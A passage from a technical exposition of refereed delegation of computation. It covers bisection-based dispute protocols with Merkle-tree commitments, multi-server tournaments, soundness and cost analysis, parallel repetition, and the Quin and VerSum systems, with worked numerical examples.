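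A random-access machine, which is closer to a real computer, can reach any word in one step, so the referee doesn't know beforehand which words an instruction will touch. It opens the word at the current position in the program and decodes it as an instruction to learn the addresses of the operands. An address may itself depend on data. If an instruction loads the word whose address is in register 3, the referee takes the address from the register, whose contents it has already checked. It then compares this address with that of the word the server opens. Without the comparison, a server could open a genuine word from the wrong place in memory, and the opening would pass.

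Each instruction reads or writes at most a small, fixed number of words, so the last step stays short. It is more complicated than for a Turing machine because the referee needs code for every processor instruction, and a mistake in that code could make it rule against an honest server. For a Turing machine, the referee needs only a short table, but programs take far longer because the head has to move through memory one cell at a time.

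### A trillion steps

Suppose the program runs for $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, on a random-access machine with $2^{25}$ 8-byte words of memory, or 268 megabytes. At a billion steps per second, the run takes about 18 minutes.

The first query concerns step $2^{39}$, and each query halves the interval. After 10 queries about a billion steps are in dispute, after 20 about a million, after 30 about a thousand, and after 40 only one. In each round, the two servers send one 32-byte root each, so over the whole search the referee receives

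$$40 \cdot 2 \cdot 32 = 2560 \text{ bytes},$$

or 2.5 kilobytes. If the servers had sent their full memories instead, it would have received more than 21 gigabytes.

Suppose the disputed instruction adds two words of memory and stores the sum in a third. The server has to open four words: the instruction, the two operands and the destination. The tree has 25 levels above the leaves, so each opening contains 25 sibling hashes, or 800 bytes, and the four together take 3.2 kilobytes. The referee computes the hashes from leaf to root five times, once for each opening and once for the write, and each pass takes 26 hashes, including the hash of the word itself. To settle a dispute about a trillion steps, the referee therefore computes 130 hashes and one addition, and it receives about 6 kilobytes over the whole dispute.

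On a Turing machine with the same memory, a single access could take up to 33 million moves of the head. If every step took that long, the run would last $2^{65}$ steps. The referee would need only 65 queries instead of 40, but the servers, at a billion steps per second, would need more than a thousand years.

Teutsch and Reitwießner let the server commit to several configurations in each round, which requires fewer rounds but more data. They also explain that to exploit a hash collision, a dishonest server would need to invent two consecutive configurations, with a valid step between them, whose roots equal two consecutive roots in the real trace. Its opponent would agree to both roots, and the referee would find the step valid. They add that for any fixed hash length, accidental collisions become likely if the task is large enough. With 32-byte hashes, the task would have to be far larger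 than this one. If every step writes one word, the whole run produces about $2^{45}$ different hashes, and the chance that any two coincide is less than one in $10^{50}$.

### More than two servers

With more than two servers, it is unsafe to group them by result and let one member of each group argue for the rest, because a dishonest server can give the right answer and then lose on purpose.

Suppose a third server, C, joins the toy example and reports 46, as A does, while B still reports 98. The referee lets C argue for both itself and A. C and B both report 97 at step 8, but at step 12 C reports 15 and B reports 53, so the referee searches between those steps. At step 10, C falsely reports 89, while B gives the correct value, 88. Both report 17 at step 9. The referee computes $17^2 + 1 = 290$, which is 88 modulo 101, and rules for B. If the referee threw out A's answer along with C's,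 it would accept B's wrong answer, 98.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum avoid this, according to Nehab and Teixeira, by sending every query to all the remaining servers. The referee looks for a step on which all of them agree, followed by one on which they don't. It then checks each server's version of the second step, removes the servers that got it wrong, and starts again with the rest. Each search removes at least one dishonest server and never an honest one. In the example, the referee finds that all three servers agree at step 9 but report 88, 88 and 89 at step 10, so it removes C. It then compares A and B as before, removes B, and is left with the answer 46.

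This is safe but slow if there are many liars, because the honest server may have to take part in a new search for each one. Somebody who registers hundreds of servers under false names could delay the result for a long time. Nehab and Teixeira therefore make every server commit to its whole trace at the start, using a second Merkle tree whose leaves are the roots for the configurations at successive steps. The referee can then walk down two of these trees together, going left at each node if the left halves differ and right if they match, until it reaches the first step on which the traces differ.

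Servers that send the same root for the whole trace can now safely form a team, because none of them can open the tree to anything the others didn't commit to. C could no longer argue for A and claim 89 at step 10, because a tree containing 89 would have a different root and put C on a different team. The teams play a knockout tournament, so the honest server needs about nine matches against 300 opponents instead of up to 300.

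However, a server must hash its configuration after every step of the initial run, even if no dispute follows. To reduce this work, Nehab and Teixeira first commit only to every $2^{24}$th configuration, and fill in the gap between two of them once a match has narrowed the dispute to that gap. They tested the method on a program that runs under Linux, calculates electricity bills for 100 households and takes about 10 billion instructions. Hashing raised the running time from 109 to 250 seconds. One honest participant then defeated 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes, with all of them running on the same 48-core machine. The honest participant did not know anything about its opponents' strategies.

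### What counts as a step

The referee enforces the agreed program, including its bugs. Ye and colleagues examine this problem in optimistic rollups, services that process blockchain transactions on outside computers and use the blockchain as referee if anyone objects. Two large rollups, Arbitrum Nitro and Optimism Bedrock, compile their software into one agreed program and define a step as one of its instructions. If the software or the compiler has a bug, an operator running a correct version would lose a dispute, because its trace would differ from the one the referee enforces. Both systems also leave out floating-point arithmetic to keep the referee's instruction set simple.

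In Specular, Ye and colleagues instead define a step as one instruction of the Ethereum virtual machine, the abstract machine on which Ethereum's own programs run. Several groups have independently implemented this machine in software, and all correct versions go through the same sequence of abstract configurations, whatever their internal design. Two servers with different software can therefore compare traces. To produce the evidence for a step, Ye and colleagues had to change 99 lines of code in one existing Ethereum program and 148 in another. A bug in one program may now leave servers running other software unaffected, and a single operator whose software follows the specification can defeat a false result.

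## The soundness proof and the cost to each party

If one of the two servers is honest, the referee in the 2011 protocol gets the right answer unless the other server finds a hash collision. The proof uses one fact about the search and one about Merkle trees.

### Why the honest server wins

Let $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_T$ be the true configurations and $c_i$ the commitment to $C_i$. When the referee asks about step $i$, the honest server sends $c_i$, but the dishonest server may send anything.

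Throughout the search, the servers agree on the commitment for the left end of the interval, $\ell$, and disagree on the one for the right end, $u$. This is true at the start, when $\ell = 0$ and $u = T$, and every query preserves it, because the midpoint becomes the left end if the servers agree on its commitment and the right end if they disagree. Each query also halves the interval, up to rounding, so after at most $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ queries the ends are neighbouring steps, $m$ and $m+1$.

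Since one of the servers is honest, the commitment they agree on for step $m$ must be $c_m$, whatever the liar has in its own memory. For step $m+1$, the honest server sends $c_{m+1}$ and the liar sends something else.

The referee then has one of the servers open the words that the next step reads or writes. If the honest server opens them, the openings are correct, so executing the step gives $c_{m+1}$ and the honest server wins with certainty. If the liar opens them, its openings must match $c_m$. Truthful openings also give $c_{m+1}$, which is not the commitment the liar sent, so the liar loses. To win, it has to pass off a false word or sibling hash as genuine, which requires a hash collision.

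The toy hash from the first section, $3a + 7b + 1$ modulo 97, is weak enough for a liar to succeed. Let the memory again hold 5, 8, 2 and 7, with root 27, and let the disputed instruction double the third word. The third word becomes 4 and the correct new root is 69. A liar that knows the collision between $(2, 7)$ and $(4, 20)$ claims that the new root is 14. It opens the original third word as 4 with the neighbour 20, and the path hashes to the original root, 27. The referee doubles 4 to get 8 and computes $3 \cdot 8 + 7 \cdot 20 + 1 = 165$, which is 68 modulo 97. It then computes $3 \cdot 72 + 7 \cdot 68 + 1 = 693$, which is 14 modulo 97, and rules for the liar.

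A liar that wins with probability $p$ could be used to find hash collisions with probability $p$. Anyone could pick a hash function at random, play both the referee and the honest server against the liar, and compare the liar's false opening with the true one. This takes at most the combined computation of the liar and an honest server, plus a little for the referee. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, assume that a program running for $t$ steps finds a collision in an $h$-bit hash with probability at most $t^2/2^h$. With a 256-bit hash and $2^{80}$ steps of computation, the liar wins with probability at most $2^{-96}$, or about one in $10^{29}$. With a 64-bit hash, the bound guarantees nothing once the liar can run $2^{32}$ steps, about four billion.

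This argument applies to a dispute in isolation. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols for two servers and for $n$ servers, with proofs in the universal composability framework, which also covers protocols that run alongside others.

### Any disputed step will do

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes the search as finding the earliest disputed step. If the servers commit to one configuration at a time, the search may find a later one, because traces that diverge can meet again. The proof still holds, because it requires only that the servers agree at $m$ and disagree at $m+1$, and that the honest server's commitment for $m$ is correct. The referee therefore has a correct starting point for the step it executes, whatever the liar claimed about earlier steps.

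The first disagreement becomes well defined if a server commits to the whole history up to a step, as in the system of van den Hooff and colleagues. Two histories that differ at one step remain different whatever the servers add later, so the search finds the step where they first differed. As with single configurations, every history must have exactly one valid commitment, so their system treats a badly built tree as a wrong computation even if it holds the correct history.

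### Silence, different running times and two liars

A server that doesn't reply in time loses, and van den Hooff and colleagues apply the same rule to a server that sends a malformed or oversized answer. These rules eliminate only dishonest servers, provided nobody blocks the honest server's messages.

On a blockchain, an attacker might delay messages, and Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker on Ethereum can do so for a total of one week. A shorter deadline for each reply could make the honest server lose the dispute, but a one-week deadline would let a dishonest server stretch 40 queries over 40 weeks by always replying at the last moment. Several systems use a chess clock instead. Each server gets one time allowance for the whole dispute, which runs down only while the referee is waiting for that server. An allowance of one week plus computing time protects the honest server and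 limits the dishonest server to the same total.

The servers may also claim different running times. Suppose A claims that the program halts after 900 steps and B claims 700. Kong and colleagues settle such cases by looking at the halting state. B has to open its configuration at step 700 and show that the machine has halted. A has to show that its machine is still running at step 700 and has halted at step 900. A server that fails to show this loses. If both succeed, they disagree about the configuration at step 700, since only B's machine has halted there, and the referee can search between steps 0 and 700. A liar therefore can't prolong the search by claiming that the program takes $2^{200}$ steps.

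If both servers are dishonest, the search still ends at a step on which they disagree, but the configuration they agree on just before it may be wrong. For example, a program that replaces $x$ by $x^2+1$ modulo 101 should reach 46 after 16 steps. Servers D and E both report 90 at step 8, where the true value is 97, and apply the rule correctly from there up to step 15, where both have 81. D then reports 98 as the result and E reports 50. Because they agree on every query, the referee ends up checking the last step. It computes $81^2 + 1 = 6562$, which is 98 modulo 101, so it exposes E but accepts D's wrong answer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that with $N$ dishonest servers, the protocol exposes $N-1$ of them and accepts the output of the last.

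The referee can sometimes detect that neither server is honest. After executing the disputed step from valid openings, it can compare the result with both servers' commitments instead of just one. If neither commitment matches, both servers lied. This check would not have helped in the example, because D's last step was correct.

### The cost with and without a dispute

Suppose the program takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ words of memory, a hash has $h$ bits, and one machine step accesses $c$ words. The approximate costs for two servers are as follows.

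| | If the servers agree | Added by a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | $\log_2 T + 1$ |
| Bits sent to the referee | two results and $2h$ | $2h\log_2 T + ch\log_2 S$ |
| Referee's work | one comparison | $\log_2 T$ comparisons, $c\log_2 S$ hashes, one step |
| Each honest server's program steps | $T$ | up to $T$ |
| Each honest server's hashes | $2S$ | up to $2S\log_2 T$ |

The referee also has to hash its input if the disputed step is the first one. In any other dispute, it starts from a commitment that the honest server supplied, so it doesn't need the input.

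Without a dispute, an honest server does little beyond running the program and building one Merkle tree over the final memory, which takes about $2S$ hashes. In a dispute, it has to reconstruct configurations it no longer has. Running from the left end of the interval to the midpoint takes $T/2$ steps for the first query, $T/4$ for the next, and so on, which adds up to less than $T$. So a dispute at most doubles the running time, apart from the hashing.

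Hashing can take longer than the replay if the memory is large. Nehab and Teixeira give the server's total effort in a dispute as $O(T + hS\log T)$, because it builds a new tree for each of the $\log_2 T$ queries. For the trillion-step program of the previous section, with 33 million words of memory, each tree takes 67 million hashes and 40 trees take 2.7 billion. At ten million hashes per second, the hashing takes about four and a half minutes, in addition to a replay of up to 18 minutes.

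The server can avoid about half of this hashing by updating the old tree instead of building a new one late in the search, when it replays so few steps that most of the memory stays the same. If each step writes at most one word, updating takes at most 26 hashes per step, so it takes fewer hashes than rebuilding once the replay is shorter than about 2.6 million steps. In this example that happens after 18 queries, and the total falls to about 1.3 billion hashes. The server must keep the whole tree for the left end of the interval, which takes about 2 gigabytes.

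### Storing more to replay less

A server can avoid most of the replay if it saves copies of its configuration, called checkpoints, during the original run. Arun and colleagues do this for neural network training, where a configuration can take up many gigabytes. The server divides the run into $q$ equal segments and saves a checkpoint for each. In a dispute, it sends all their hashes at once. The referee picks the segment in which the servers part ways, and the servers rerun only that segment, again with $q$ checkpoints. The share of the program that they rerun is

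$$\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2} + \frac{1}{q^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{q-1}.$$

For the trillion-step program, whose configuration takes 268 megabytes, the choice of $q$ has these effects:

| Segments | Rounds of search | Hashes from each server | Storage | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 GB | up to 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 190 | 5.4 GB | 5.3% |
| 100 | 7 | 693 | 27 GB | 1.0% |

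Even 693 hashes take up only 22 kilobytes, so the difference hardly affects the referee, but it does affect the servers. With 20 segments they replay for about one minute instead of 18. However, they replay only if somebody disputes the result, while they have to store the checkpoints on every run. Fewer checkpoints may therefore be better when disputes are rare and configurations are large. Arun and colleagues estimate that for a language model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints of the parameters take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes.

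Kong and colleagues instead have each server commit to its whole trace before any dispute arises, which takes $O(S + T\log S)$ time. If every step of the trillion-step program writes a word, the server must compute 29 trillion hashes. At ten million per second, this would take 33 days, compared with 18 minutes for the program itself. Storing the roots alone would take 35 terabytes.

Nehab and colleagues reduce the number of hashes by making each step much larger. The referee would normally have to do more work to check a larger step at the end, so the server gives a cryptographic proof of that step that the referee can check quickly. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, but the server has to do it only if a match reaches that final check.

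### Ten servers instead of two

With $N$ servers, the referee can let every pair that disagrees play a match and accept the answer of a server that wins all its matches. Ten servers play at most

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} = \frac{10 \cdot 9}{2} = 45$$

matches. The honest server wins every match it plays, so at least one server is undefeated. There may be others, but any server with a different answer has lost to the honest one, so all the undefeated servers have the right answer. If a liar beats the honest server in a single match with probability at most $\delta$, the whole procedure fails with probability at most $(N-1)\delta$. The matches between liars don't count, since their outcomes can't make the referee accept a wrong answer.

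All 45 matches can run at the same time, but the honest server may have to play nine of them at once, and each liar can steer its match to a different part of the run. If the referee instead runs one match at a time and removes the loser, as in the noisy oracle protocol of 1988, ten servers need at most nine matches. With the trillion-step program and no checkpoints, nine matches in a row could require almost three hours of replay. According to Nehab and colleagues, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed both a parallel and a sequential version. With many liars, the sequential version is slow and the parallel version can overload the honest server.

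Merging servers that claim the same output, as Arun and colleagues do, can reduce the number of matches. If nine liars all return the same wrong answer, one match could eliminate them together. But unless the servers have committed to their whole traces, a liar can join the honest server's group and lose on purpose, as server C did in the previous section. The referee can guard against this by removing only the server that lost and letting another member of its group play the next match, so that the honest server eventually gets its turn. In the worst case this takes nine matches, the same number as without merging.

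Nehab and colleagues require commitments to the whole trace, so they can merge equal claims safely. They combine the parallel and sequential schedules by dividing the surviving claims into small groups and letting all pairs within a group play at once, so the honest side typically plays one, three or seven matches at a time. A claim that fails to win its group is eliminated only after it has failed too many times for blocked messages to be the reason. They estimate that a dispute with any realistic number of opponents ends within two to five weeks, counting one week for each period in which an attacker could block messages.

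### Repeating a protocol in parallel

In the hash-based protocol, the referee can make the error as small as it likes by using a longer hash. A statistically sound protocol relies on random questions, and a liar may have a noticeable chance of answering them without being caught. Repeating the protocol several times, one after another, reduces that chance but multiplies the number of rounds. Running the copies in parallel keeps the number of rounds the same, but the liar sees the questions from every copy before answering any of them and might coordinate its answers.

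For a Boolean function, one whose value is 0 or 1, this doesn't help the liar much. Suppose a two-server protocol for such a function has statistical error $\varepsilon$. The referee runs $r$ copies in parallel, with $r$ odd and fresh random coins for each copy, and outputs the majority result. The parallel repetition theorem then bounds its error by

$$(2\sqrt{\varepsilon})^r.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/100$ and 11 copies, the error is at most about one in 50 million.

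The proof treats the dispute as an interactive proof with a single prover. The honest server follows a fixed procedure, so it and the referee together act as one verifier. The liar is the prover, and it tries to convince this verifier that $f(x)$ is the opposite of its true value. In one copy it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument holds however much computation the combined verifier does.

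The tree of conversations that Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz used in 1988 can also be used to bound the prover's chance of winning several copies. Here each leaf counts the coin sequences that make the verifier accept the false statement. Each value higher in the tree is the sum of the values just below it where the verifier speaks, and their maximum where the prover speaks. The value at the root, divided by the number of all coin sequences, is the prover's best chance. For two copies in parallel, each leaf holds the product of the two copies' counts, because their coins are independent. If the prover can choose between values of 3 and 5 in one copy and between 2 and 4 in the other, the best it can get is $5 \cdot 4 = 20$, the product of the two maxima. Likewise, the sum over all pairs is the product of the two sums. The prover's best chance of winning both copies is therefore the product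 of its best chances in each, and it wins $j$ given copies with probability at most $\varepsilon^j$.

To make the referee output the wrong bit, the liar must win more than half of the $r$ copies. There are at most $2^r$ such sets of copies, and the liar wins every copy in a given set with probability at most $\varepsilon^{r/2}$. Multiplying the two gives the theorem's bound, $(4\varepsilon)^{r/2}$. This bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/4$, but a more careful count gives $(4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))^{r/2}$, which shrinks with $r$ for any $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$.

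The argument depends on having a single prover with unlimited computing power. The product rule can fail for two provers that cooperate but can't communicate, and parallel repetition does not always reduce the error of a protocol that is only computationally sound. The restriction to Boolean functions matters less because, if the output is a long file, the referee can have both servers commit to their results and then run the copies on the yes-or-no question of whether A's file is correct.

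## Quin and VerSum: the first working systems, 2011 to 2014

The soundness proof assumes that all honest servers go through exactly the same configurations. Ordinary programs often violate this assumption because they read the clock, wait for the network, and store data wherever the operating system puts it. To use refereed delegation on real software, engineers have to decide what belongs to the configuration and keep everything else from affecting it.

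### Quin: a Windows program as a trace

Quin, the prototype of the 2011 protocol, works on compiled Windows programs for x86 processors. Canetti and colleagues tested it in several settings on live cloud servers and concluded that the protocol was practical and efficient for both the servers and the client. Riva links to the source code in *Research*, a list of his projects.

The configuration of such a program consists of the processor's registers and the process memory, where the operating system keeps the running program's instructions and data. According to van den Hooff and colleagues, Quin keeps the state in a Merkle tree that describes this memory. A 32-bit program can address 4 gigabytes, or about a billion 4-byte words, so a tree over every possible address has 30 levels. Most programs use only a small part of that range, and the empty regions take very little hashing.

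The binary search ends at a single instruction, which the referee has to execute. x86 instructions are 1 to 15 bytes long, so the referee may have to open up to five neighbouring words to read one. Some instructions also have no fixed limit on how much work they do. A repeated copy instruction can move a million words, and the referee would have to open all of them if it treated the instruction as one step. But the processor copies one element at a time and updates a counter in a register after each, so each repetition can count as a separate step.

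The servers need a way to stop a compiled program after a given number of instructions and record its memory. For this, Canetti and colleagues cite Pin and DynInst, existing tools that insert extra code into compiled programs. The referee needs software that imitates the processor for one instruction, and for this they cite PyEmu, an existing x86 emulator written in Python.

### Making an ordinary program repeatable

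A program that reads the clock can make an honest server contradict itself. Suppose that in the small memory from the first section, with the words 5, 8, 2 and 7 and the root 27, the 7 is a time the program read from the clock. In a dispute, the server reruns part of the program to reconstruct this configuration. The clock now gives 9, so the server computes a root of 28 instead of 27. The referee can't settle the dispute by executing the step itself, because it would get a different time from the clock.

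The time may have no influence on the program's result, but the referee sees only hashes, and a hash changes completely whether the difference matters or not. Many other things can cause such differences:

- Windows can load a program at a random address, as a protection against attackers. Two servers with the same data then store different addresses for it.
- A random number generator may take its seed from the operating system.
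- A file or a network message may arrive in pieces of different sizes.
- Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, may finish in a different order. If one thread adds 1 to a shared number and another doubles it, 5 becomes 12 or 11, depending on which goes first.
- Floating-point results can differ between graphics processors.

Some of these are easy to fix in advance. The servers can agree on a seed, a starting time and a memory layout, and run the threads one after another in a set order. System calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, are harder because the answers come from outside the program. One solution is to prepare all the answers beforehand and make them part of the input. Ye and colleagues describe how developers of optimistic rollups do this by modifying the program so that components called oracles supply prepared data in place of input,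 output and anything else that could vary. The referee must be able to check that data against a hash it already holds, or a dishonest server could invent an answer from the operating system. Operators normally run the unmodified program, so somebody also has to make sure that the two versions always give the same results.

The alternative is to put the operating system inside the machine. Nehab and Teixeira use an emulated computer with a RISC-V processor, which has a simpler design than x86. The machine's configuration includes the contents of its drives as well as its memory and registers. Linux runs inside it, so a system call is a series of instructions that the referee can check one by one. The emulated clock can count instructions instead of seconds. The machine can run ordinary Linux programs, but emulation is slower than running them directly, and the operating system's own instructions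 make the trace longer.

### Inputs that keep growing

Quin has to run the whole program again if the input changes even slightly. An x86 program can read and change any part of its memory at any time, so a small change early in the run may affect everything after it. This doesn't matter to a customer who wants one result from one fixed input, but some inputs keep growing, and van den Hooff and colleagues built VerSum for these in 2014.

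VerSum's main example is the Bitcoin blockchain, a public list of all Bitcoin payments, which gains a new block of transactions about every ten minutes. In January 2014 it took up 14 gigabytes, too much for phones to store, so users asked a company for their balance and had to trust the answer. Bitcoin's developers could have added a hash of all balances to the blockchain, but that would have helped with only one kind of question, and every further kind would have needed another change to the protocol. VerSum needs no changes to Bitcoin. The user's device asks several servers to process the list and settles any disagreement between them.

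The servers have to show that the entire new computation is correct, not just the latest addition. Van den Hooff and colleagues point out that checking the additions one at a time doesn't scale if there are many, so they looked for a way to reuse the old trace as part of the new one.

### Functional programs and their histories

VerSum accepts only purely functional programs. In such a program, a function's result depends only on its arguments, and the function does nothing except return that result. It can't read the clock or change a variable elsewhere in memory, which removes most of the causes of disagreement listed above. The server can also reuse an earlier result if the program calls a function again with the same arguments.

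Instead of memory states, the server records a computation history, which is a list of function calls and returns. Van den Hooff and colleagues explain it with three functions:

$$F(x) = G(x) + H(x), \qquad G(x) = 2\,H(2x), \qquad H(x) = x + 1.$$

The history of $F(5)$ has eight records. Each return record also contains the number of records the call took up, including the call and return records.

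| Record | Event | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | call $F(5)$ | |
| 2 | call $G(5)$ | |
| 3 | call $H(10)$ | |
| 4 | $H(10)$ returns 11 | 2 |
| 5 | $G(5)$ returns 22 | 4 |
| 6 | call $H(5)$ | |
| 7 | $H(5)$ returns 6 | 2 |
| 8 | $F(5)$ returns 28 | 8 |

Suppose a dishonest server claims that $G(5)$ returns 23 and that $F(5)$ is therefore 29. The referee asks both servers for a hash of their first four records, and the hashes match. The hashes of the first six records differ, and so do those of the first five. The servers therefore disagree about record 5.

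The referee finds the right record with a procedure called DetermineNext. It starts at record 4, the last record in the agreed part. This is a return with length 2, so the referee notes that $H(10)$ is 11 and goes back two records, to record 2. There it finds a call to $G(5)$ that has not returned yet. It runs $G(5)$ itself, but when the function calls $H(10)$, it takes the value 11 from the history instead of computing it. It doubles 11 to get 22, and the server that claimed 23 loses.

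The lengths let the referee skip finished calls, which in real programs may take hours to compute. If the disputed record were number 8, the referee would start at record 7, note that $H(5)$ is 6, and go back to record 5. There it would note that $G(5)$ is 22 and go back four records, to the call of $F(5)$. It would then only have to add 22 and 6.

The referee doesn't hold the history, so the server sends the records that DetermineNext reads, along with hashes that prove they belong to the agreed part. Arguments and return values can also be very large, so VerSum stores them in authenticated data structures, which extend Merkle trees to structures such as dictionaries. The server then has to send only the parts that the function uses.

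### Reusing an old history

A server that has already computed $G(5)$ can copy records 2 to 5 into any other history that needs them. To reuse records as a log grows, the program has to be written so that it repeats its earlier calls. Suppose a function sums a log by calling itself on all entries but the newest and then adding the newest. For a log with the entries 5, 8, 2 and 7, the result is 22 and the history has ten records, including those for the empty log. If a fifth entry, 4, is added, the new history consists of a call on the five entries, the ten old records, and a return of 26, so the server has to compute only one addition.

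The more common way to add up a list is to carry a running total from one entry to the next. If the function started from the newest entry, 4, the call that handles the 7 would receive a total of 4 instead of the previous 0. Every later total would also change, so no call would have the same arguments as before and the server could not reuse any earlier results. Van den Hooff and colleagues therefore advise programmers not to pass a running total as an argument.

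### SeqHash

The server also needs a short commitment to each history, and an ordinary Merkle tree is unsuitable. A tree over the records $a, b, c, d$ hashes the pairs $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$. If the server puts a new record $x$ in front, the pairs become $(x, a)$ and $(b, c)$, with $d$ left over, and it has to recompute everything. Balanced trees with a flexible shape are easy to join, but the same records can form trees with different shapes and therefore different root hashes. Two honest servers that built the same history in different orders would then appear to disagree.

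Van den Hooff and colleagues solved both problems with a structure called SeqHash, in which the records themselves determine the shape of the tree. The server hashes each record to get a sequence of random-looking bits and compares neighbours one bit at a time. If the left one has a 1 and the right one has a 0, they merge. For six records, this might look as follows:

| Record | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ |
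|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second bit | merged | merged | 1 | 0 | merged | merged |

The first bit merges $b$ with $c$ and $f$ with $g$, and the second merges $d$ with $e$. A record whose neighbours have both merged with others moves to the next round alone. The round ends when no two unmerged records are adjacent, and the next round treats the merged pairs in the same way.

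The server treats the ends of the list differently because records may be added there later. If a record $a$ with first bit 0 comes before $b$, the server leaves $a$ as a separate tree, since a record with first bit 1 might still be added to its left. If one is, it merges with $a$, and the pairs $bc$, $de$ and $fg$ don't change. Joining two long histories therefore changes only a few nodes near the join. Finally, the server hashes the roots of all the remaining trees together into a single value.

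At most a third of the nodes in a round can stay unmerged, apart from those at the ends, so each round leaves at most two thirds as many nodes as before. A history of 195 million records therefore takes at most about 47 rounds.

Anyone can add transactions to Bitcoin, so an attacker might look for transactions that make the tree lopsided and the servers slow. In SeqHash, this would require neighbouring records whose hash bits repeatedly keep them from merging. Two different neighbours have a 1 in 4 chance of merging at each bit, so the chance that they are still unmerged after 100 bits is $(3/4)^{100}$, or about one in three trillion. Identical neighbours would never merge this way because their bits are the same, so SeqHash merges them at the start of each round.

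### The Bitcoin experiment

To test VerSum, van den Hooff and colleagues had it compute the set of unspent Bitcoin outputs. A Bitcoin transaction spends outputs of earlier transactions and creates new ones, and the unspent outputs are the money that people currently hold. The program, which took 123 lines of code, calls itself on all blocks before the newest one and then processes the transactions in the newest block. The researchers also wrote two programs of about the same length, one that lists each account's incoming payments and one that registers names on the blockchain.

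The input was the blockchain of January 2014, with 279,000 blocks and about 30 million transactions. The server used one processor core, one hard disk and 256 gigabytes of memory, most of which held recently used disk data. The original run took 25 hours and produced 195 million records. With all arguments and return values, the records took up about 365 gigabytes, 26 times as much as the blockchain. The developers of an ordinary Bitcoin program reported processing 9.1 gigabytes in 4.5 hours, a rate at which the full 14-gigabyte blockchain would take about seven hours. The machines may have differed, but this suggests that recording the history made the computation three or four times slower.

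Adding a new block took 1.12 seconds on average. This is the main advantage over rerunning the program, because about 150 new blocks would arrive during a 25-hour run and the server would never catch up.

Once the referee knows the root hash of the set of unspent outputs, it can ask any server whether a particular output is in the set and check the reply against the root. The server handled the three kinds of request at these speeds:

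| Request | Per second, data in memory | Per second, data on disk | Size of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this output unspent? | 4,000 | 76 | under 4.3 KB |
| Hash of the first $m$ records | 87 | 9 | 32 bytes |
| Proof of the next record | 55 | 6 | 10 to 600 KB |

The figure of 4,000 requests per second therefore applies only to simple lookups made after the computation is finished, with the data already in memory. The rate falls by a factor of more than 50 if the server has to read from its hard disk. All these figures are from 2014, and a server with a modern solid-state disk would probably slow down much less.

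Disputes are slower than lookups but still quick. Searching 195 million records takes 28 queries, so at these speeds the servers need about a third of a second with the data in memory and about three seconds with the data on disk. A network round trip of 50 milliseconds per query would add 1.4 seconds. The referee limits the length of a history so that no search takes more than 60 queries.

VerSum's servers store SeqHashes for many sections of the history during the original run, so they don't have to replay the computation in a dispute. To get the hash of the first $m$ records, a server joins the SeqHashes of a few sections. In this experiment, work that could have required a 25-hour rerun took seconds with the stored hashes.

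Van den Hooff and colleagues expect disputes to be rare, because a client that catches a dishonest server can publish the proof and warn others not to use that server. Servers would have to sign their answers for this to work, since otherwise anyone could invent a false answer and blame it on a competitor.

### How large should a step be?

In VerSum, the search requires 1.8 kilobytes of hashes from the two servers together, but the proof of the next record can be more than 300 times as large. The proof is largest for a function that processes a full block of 6,000 transactions. The function makes one call per transaction, and the referee needs the result of every call. These results are about 70 bytes each, or 420 kilobytes in total, and the hashes that prove them account for most of the rest.

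The programmer can reduce this by splitting a long function in two, with the first part passing its variables to the second. Very short functions are better left out of the history. If $H$ had no records, the referee would compute $x + 1$ whenever it ran $F$ or $G$, and the history of $F(5)$ would have four records instead of eight.

Larger steps hardly shorten the search. At a billion instructions per second, a 25-hour run has 90 trillion instructions, and searching them all takes 47 queries, compared with 28 for 195 million function calls and returns. Larger steps help the servers, which can feasibly record that many calls and returns but not 90 trillion memory states. However, the referee has to run a whole function, and programmers have to write in a style that many of them don't use. Quin's referee executes a single instruction of an existing program, but it needs an x86 emulator, and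 the servers' memory has to match byte for byte.

Single-instruction steps also make upgrades harder. When the referee enforces one particular compiled program, as in Arbitrum Nitro and Optimism Bedrock, even an upgrade that only makes the program faster changes its instructions, so the referee has to adopt the new version. Ye and colleagues consider this a security risk for rollups, because whoever can approve an upgrade can also change what the referee accepts as correct.

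## Settling a dispute in one round without hash functions, 2011 to 2012

In Quin and VerSum, the client finds a disputed step by asking one question at a time, so the servers must stay online until the search ends. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a hypothetical customer who rents time on a supercomputer at night and later gets the result by e-mail, with a certificate that it is correct. This customer wants to send one message and receive one reply.

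With two servers, a referee can settle a dispute in one round for many computations. In *Two protocols for delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012) give a protocol in which the referee sends each server all its questions at once and decides from the two replies which server to believe. They posted a first version in September 2011. The protocol uses no hash function and is statistically sound. However, the referee must keep its questions to each server secret from the other, and the computation must parallelise well.

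### Which computations qualify

The protocol works for log-space uniform circuits of polylogarithmic depth. For an input of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so a typical circuit might have a depth of $20^2 = 400$ and billions of gates. The machine that generates a log-space uniform circuit can store only a few numbers of 20 or 30 bits, but this can be enough if the wiring follows a pattern. To describe a tree that computes the OR of a million bits, the machine only needs the rule that gate $j$ on each level takes its inputs from gates $2j$ and $2j+1$ on the level below.

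According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the class includes everything that parallel computers can do in polylogarithmic time, such as checking whether a network contains a route between two points. But nobody knows a shallow circuit for a program that replaces $x$ with $x^2+1$ modulo a thousand-digit number a trillion times, because each step needs the result of the one before. The hash-based protocol handles such a program easily.

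### Low-degree extensions

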